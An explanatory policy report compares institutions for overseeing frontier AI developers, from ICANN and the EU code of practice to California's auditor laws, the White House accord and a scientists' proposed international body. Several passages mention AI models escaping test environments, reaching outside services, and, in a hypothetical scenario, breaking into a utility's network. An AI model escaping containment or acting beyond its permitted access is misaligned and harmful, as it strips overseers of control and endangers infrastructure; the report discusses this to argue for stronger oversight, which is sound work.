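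Governments have no votes on ICANN's board, but they advise it through their own committee. If they all agree, the board can reject their advice only by a 60% vote, and must then look for a solution both sides can accept. ICANNWiki's *CCWG-Accountability Work Stream 1* traces this idea through the drafts of ICANN's 2016 reforms. Case papers on ICANN's website (2016) describe how a committee of the board unanimously accepted governments' advice to stop one application for .africa. The applicant appealed, and in 2015 an independent panel found that ICANN had broken its own rules, partly because the board had not looked into the governments' reasons. The name still went to a rival applicant supported by the African Union.

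Until 2016 the US government oversaw part of ICANN's work under a contract. When the contract ended, a new association called the Empowered Community became the main check on the board. Its five members are the three bodies for internet addresses and domain endings, the users' committee and the governments' committee (ICANN staff paper, 2016). The Empowered Community formally appoints every director except the president and can remove them, as BTW Media explains. The governments' committee cannot vote when the other members challenge a board decision based on its advice. BTW Media points out that directors owe their duties to ICANN and not to whoever nominated them, so the users' director is not really the users' delegate.

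The five bodies can also demand to see records. In 2019 the nonprofit that controlled .org agreed to sell it to a private equity firm for more than $1 billion. Domain Incite's *Community revolts over ICANN's auction proceeds power grab* reports that the body for internet addresses then used this right for the first time, requesting board minutes to help decide whether to use its powers against the sale. ICANN blocked the sale in April 2020. Two weeks earlier, California's attorney general, who supervises nonprofits in the state, had sent ICANN a letter urging it to do so, which may well have mattered more than the request.

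Critics think the companies that ICANN regulates have too much influence over it. Most of its income comes from fees on businesses that run and sell domain names, and CircleID's *Failure in ICANN's Governance Framework* claims that directors with industry ties have captured the board. Even so, ICANN has an advantage that no AI body has, because a company needs a contract with it to run a top-level domain such as .com and loses that business if it loses the contract. A frontier AI developer owns its models and can use them without being entered in a central list.

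The UN has convened the Internet Governance Forum every year since 2006. Anyone can attend, and an advisory group appointed by the UN Secretary-General plans the programme. Governments, companies and users take part as equals, which was easier to arrange because the forum makes no binding decisions and oversees nobody. Participants choose what to present, so an AI developer could attend every session without disclosing anything. The forum has been useful for meeting people and airing complaints, and the UN made it permanent in December 2025.

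### Forty initiatives on corporate conduct

Many industries, including coffee, timber, clothing and mining, have tried something between the two. From the 1990s, campaigners and companies jointly wrote standards for these industries, often because governments would not regulate them. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examines 40 of these initiatives, which together have more than 10,000 member companies. MSI Integrity is a nonprofit that began as a project at Harvard Law School.

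To qualify, an initiative had to have more than one kind of stakeholder on its main decision-making body, set standards for members in more than one country, and affect human rights. MSI Integrity interviewed hundreds of people over a decade, read more than 1,500 pages of procedures, and invited all 40 initiatives to check its data. It concluded that the initiatives were good places to build trust and learn, but had failed to detect abuses, punish companies or compensate victims.

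| What an initiative might do | How many did |
|---|---|
| Give affected people a seat on the governing body | 13% |
| Publish its monitoring reports | Half of those reviewed that monitor members |
| Name the members it has suspended or expelled | 11 of the 18 that can discipline members |
| Disclose the outcomes of complaints | 7 of the 27 with a complaints procedure |
| Measure its effects on affected people within the past five years | 5 of the 20 oldest |

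Nearly all the initiatives had both companies and civil society on their boards, but campaign groups had less money and time for technical meetings. They also usually needed a majority or a consensus to change the rules, so a company that liked the existing ones could keep them by delaying. A member could leave if a dispute went badly. Most initiatives did not require unannounced inspections. MSI Integrity's *A Decade of Research Finds Systemic Failures* (2020) mentions tea that two well-known schemes had certified even though some workers earned as little as 14 cents a day.

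In the study, MSI Integrity judged initiatives largely by what they publish, and it acknowledges that it could not measure the effects of all 40 on the ground. Missing procedures are a bad sign, but they don't prove that workers would have been just as badly off without the scheme. Only one of the 40 belonged to the technology industry. MSI Integrity also blames the failures on the corporate form itself and wants workers and communities to own more businesses, but a count of complaints procedures is far from enough to support either position.

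Bennett Freeman, who helped to found or run four of the initiatives, replied on a blog hosted by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that it was too early to give up on them. He argued that they were meant to supplement governments, and that each had achieved things that once seemed impossible. One of the four, the Global Network Initiative, is the technology scheme in the study and sets rules for how internet companies respond to government censorship and surveillance. Freeman conceded that direct effects are hard to prove, and that a scheme for clothing workers had suffered from having no trade unions on its board. Neither he nor MSI Integrity thinks a voluntary body can replace a law, so they disagree less than their titles suggest.

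Some multi-party bodies have done better. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing brands signed a safety agreement with trade unions. Unions and brands had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories, and the inspection reports were public. The agreement was legally binding, and when unions took one brand to arbitration for failing to pay its share of repairs, the brand settled for $2.3 million. AI developers could sign a similar contract with evaluators, employees' representatives or each other without waiting for a legislature, but none has yet promised outsiders anything comparable.

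### Scientific panels

Two international panels assess the evidence on AI but do not set rules. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Britain's summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide the final text. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

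The UN's panel has a broader mandate and a more formal appointment process. The Secretary-General proposed its 40 members, and the General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. They serve for three years and, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, are independent of any government, institution or company. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, which makes the two panels less independent of each other.

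The UN panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July and covers seven areas, including AI science, the economy, human rights and child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that the central difficulty is that governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it is clear, acting may be too late. The panel also counted more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines worldwide. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that the panel found hardly anyone tests whether they work.

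Neither panel can require a developer to disclose anything. People often compare them with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but climate scientists work largely with temperature and satellite readings that public bodies collect and share. A panel on AI has to work mostly from what companies publish, so it can identify a weak argument in a system card but can't discover a test that the company left out. The UN panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the newest models themselves, so even a summary of public evidence is useful to them.

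Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that such panels depend on a fragile balance between scientists' need for freedom from political influence and governments' need for findings that fit political realities. Secret evidence would make that balance harder to keep. If only the American members could see a developer's tests, the other members and the governments that voted for the panel would have to trust the Americans.

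The UN created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a forum to discuss the panel's findings. Governments, companies, academics and civil society met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador as co-chairs. In UN News' *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*, the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, says that frontier developers are concentrated in two countries, which leaves the others "with a lot of questions". Countries can raise these questions at the Dialogue, but it can't oblige anyone to answer. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* notes that the panel's role is scientific, not regulatory, and that a fuller report is due next year.

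### How Europe negotiated its code

The EU developed its code of practice under the AI Act through one of the largest negotiations yet held on AI rules. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations registered to take part when talks began in September 2024. They included developers, other businesses, academics, campaign groups and officials. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including Bengio, to chair four working groups and write the text. Participants commented on three drafts, and the final version came out in July 2025, about two months late.

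Participants did not have equal access to the chairs, because developers also had their own workshops with them. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the largest companies a privileged position. In the large online meetings, other participants could do little more than vote on which written questions the chairs would answer. There was a reasonable case for meeting developers separately, since they would have to follow the rules and knew which ones were practical. But the same argument would justify separate workshops for the people the rules were meant to protect.

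Campaigners also lost some arguments about substance. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that signatories had to assess to a list of risks they could consider. Reporters Without Borders, which defends journalists, withdrew because the draft did too little to protect reliable information. Outsiders cannot tell how much the workshops influenced these changes, because many governments and businesses were also pressing for a simpler code.

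The companies didn't get everything they wanted either. Meta refused to sign the finished code, complaining that it went further than the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed all of it. The drafters worked mostly from published research and participants' submissions, so they had to write rules for risks that only the developers had measured. Their role ended when they finished the code. The AI Office enforces the Act, and a campaign group that spent ten months on the code has no right to see the reports written under it.

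### Private verifiers in California

California is trying to create a supply of state-vetted AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, they set up two tiers. Anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law will have to register with the state, from January 2029 under the law as signed. Auditors can also apply for a government credential as an *independent verification organisation*.

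A registered auditor can't review its own earlier work or have a financial or business interest that would be expected to impair its judgement. It also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months, so a developer's former head of safety couldn't audit her old department until a year after leaving that job. The auditor's reports must include the scope, the results with supporting documents, and measures to fix problems, and the auditor must keep them for at least ten years.

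The laws don't require any developer to have an audit, but one encourages audits by letting them reduce a company's legal liability if its AI causes harm. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported. But developers can still decline an audit or look for a lenient verifier, and a company that wants protection from lawsuits has a strong reason to look for a lenient one. The state could counter this by assigning verifiers, as in the Gujarat experiment, or by withdrawing the credentials of any that miss serious problems.

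An earlier version of SB 813 called these bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Changing the name was sensible, because a licensed auditing firm doesn't represent workers or users. The public influences these bodies only through the state officials who grant the credential, so its influence depends heavily on how demanding those officials are.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of stationing verifiers inside frontier companies and of a "kill switch" that the government could check. Embedded verifiers with a state credential would have public authority behind them, which METR does not have at Anthropic.

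### The White House accord

The federal government has preferred to let companies supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that current or former leaders of Microsoft and Amazon also attended the meeting but did not sign.

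The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the commitments at length. Each company will:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check it too;
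- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

Only the company and those it hires take part in this arrangement. The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments includes telling the government or the public what the auditor found. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common auditor or agreed testing method, although the companies promised to meet regularly and develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Avani Desai has an interest in the subject because her firm sells AI audits, but she raises a good question when she calls the accord a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*).

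On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the force will work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027. These groups are much like those Jack Clark wanted developers to listen to, but the force will consult them without giving them seats.

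The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the companies again. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by the end of the year each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and should announce how it will implement its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Deadlines are an improvement on principles alone, because outsiders can at least see whether a company has named an auditor.

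In a statement from the same meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies do not pose an immediate and widespread threat to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and messages secret. They may be right, but the companies that made the discoveries helped deliver this reassurance, and an outside cryptographer would want to see the analysis behind it.

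### Citizens' panels

Developers have also asked the public what AI should do. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and found that about half of its ideas also appeared in the company's own list. A small model trained on the public's version did as well in language and mathematics as one trained on the company's, and showed less bias on a standard test.

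The same year, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways of collecting public views. In August 2025 it reported on another exercise, in which more than 1,000 people from around the world compared possible answers from its models. OpenAI checked their preferences against its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed some passages where the two differed.

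These panels did affect decisions, though not very large ones. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, and credited the public exercise. But in each case the company set the question, decided which answers to adopt and could have ignored all of them. The participants discussed how a chatbot should talk to people, but nobody showed them unpublished tests or asked them whether the company should train its next model.

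Citizens' panels can handle harder questions if they have enough time and their recommendations go to people who can act on them. Ireland's parliament set up an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens in 2016 to consider, among other things, the country's near-total ban on abortion. The members heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners over five weekends and recommended a change. A parliamentary committee took up their proposals, and voters ended the ban in a 2018 referendum. An assembly on AI could advise a legislature on how much risk people will accept, though it would need experts it trusted to explain the secret evidence.

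### The scientists' proposal

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to oversee models capable of serious hacking. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the body would set standards for containing such models and keep a register of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. Developers would initially test frontier models on machines cut off from outside networks, under independent oversight. The signatories asked companies to adopt strict containment at once, without waiting for governments to agree.

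*400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), a Russian report on the letter, quotes David Lie of the University of Toronto, who said that models breaking out of test environments were the direct reason for the letter. The proposal directly addresses that problem, because OpenAI's agents could not have reached Hugging Face from a machine without an internet connection. But a developer also needs to know how a model behaves with the tools and websites it will eventually use, and an isolated laboratory cannot reproduce all of them.

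Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. He regards the recent incidents as engineering failures, not as evidence that AI threatens humanity's existence. Even if he is right, this is a rather weak objection to the proposal, because containment standards and incident registers are meant for engineering failures. Airlines, for example, report faults that endanger only their passengers. His view matters more to how much power the body should have. If the worst outcome is a stolen database, a technical committee might be enough, but a danger to everyone would justify inspectors who can enter a laboratory uninvited.

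The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. The Act gives European officials real powers, but it mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. It largely exempts research and testing before then, which is when the summer's escapes happened. It also can't make a developer in California or China keep a test machine offline if the company never sells the model in Europe.

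Other people have suggested similar bodies. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed an international council for technological stability. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants an international standards body for new models. 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea. Companies may find standards easier to support than oversight because they would help write the standards.

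The International Atomic Energy Agency is the obvious precedent. Its member states sign agreements that let its inspectors visit nuclear sites, and its board can report violations to the UN Security Council. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but there is no equally simple way to measure whether a model is dangerous. The politics may be even harder. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* judged in September 2025 that American opposition would probably stop an earlier appeal for international limits from achieving much. The Trump administration has since agreed to talk to China about AI, but the administration's own accord keeps oversight inside the companies.

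### The models side by side

The table puts the same questions to each model. "Developers" means the companies whose conduct is at issue.

| Model | Who sits | Who chose them | What evidence they see | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | Business, technical, academic and user representatives; governments advise | Mostly a nominating committee and the bodies concerned | Its own records, which member bodies can inspect | Who runs internet endings, and on what terms |
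| Internet Governance Forum | Anyone who comes | Themselves | Whatever others present | Nothing binding |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The Secretary-General and General Assembly | Mostly published research | The content of its reports |
| Drafting of the EU code | Nearly 1,000 participants and 13 chairs | Participants registered; the AI Office picked the chairs | Published research and submissions | The text, subject to official approval |
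| California's verifiers | Private auditors | The state approves them; developers hire them | What the audit covers | Whether a developer complies with state law |
| White House accord | Company teams, an auditor and a board committee | Developers | Internal controls and reports on them | How the company fixes problems |
| Companies' citizens' panels | About 1,000 members of the public | Developers and their partners | Example rules and answers | Nothing binding |
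| Scientists' proposed body | Not settled | Governments, presumably | Tests and incident reports | Containment standards |

In the existing models of AI governance, the people who can see a developer's internal information were hired by that developer, while people chosen by others see mostly what it has published. ICANN avoids this split because the member bodies that help choose its directors can also demand its records. An AI body could adopt that rule without copying the rest of ICANN. The UN panel, for example, would be far more useful if even five of its members could read developers' incident logs under a duty of secrecy and tell the other members whether the published account was fair.

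### One discovery under three models

Suppose a developer has signed both the EU code and the White House accord. On 1 March its staff find that an unreleased model can break into the control systems of power stations without human help. No incident has occurred, and the company plans to use the model for its own research straight away and release it on 1 June.

| | White House accord | EU code | UN scientific panel |
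|---|---|---|---|
| **March** | Staff and the internal team know | Staff know | Nobody on the panel knows |
| **April and May** | The outside auditor and board committee may find out, depending on when they next review the controls | Outside evaluators usually test the model before release | Still nobody |
| **1 June** | Nobody else has to be told | The AI Office receives a report on the model | Members can read whatever the company publishes |
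| **Later** | The board committee follows up | The AI Office can ask questions and test the model | The finding may appear in the next report |
| **Who can stop the release** | The company | The company beforehand; afterwards the EU can restrict or withdraw the model in Europe | The company |

Other rules would fill some of the gaps. Under SB 53, California's emergency office might receive a summary of the risk from internal use within about three months, and the developer might let US government testers try the model under their voluntary agreement. But under all three governance models, an engineer at a power station would learn nothing in March, when she could start to strengthen her defences. None of the three requires the company to warn her employer, though a responsible company probably would do so privately.

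The timing changes if something goes wrong. Suppose that on 20 March the model escapes from a test and breaks into a utility's network. A signatory of the EU code would probably have to report this to the AI Office within five days, although its lawyers might argue that an unreleased model falls outside the Act. Under the accord, the company would have to report only to its own board. The scientists' register would record the incident, and other developers could check their own test machines for the same weakness.

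The scientists propose independent overseers at the test, who could know about the capability on 1 March. Verifiers stationed inside the company could also know that day, if California goes ahead with them. Either group would then need to contact an official with the authority to delay the model's internal use, and the United States has no such official.
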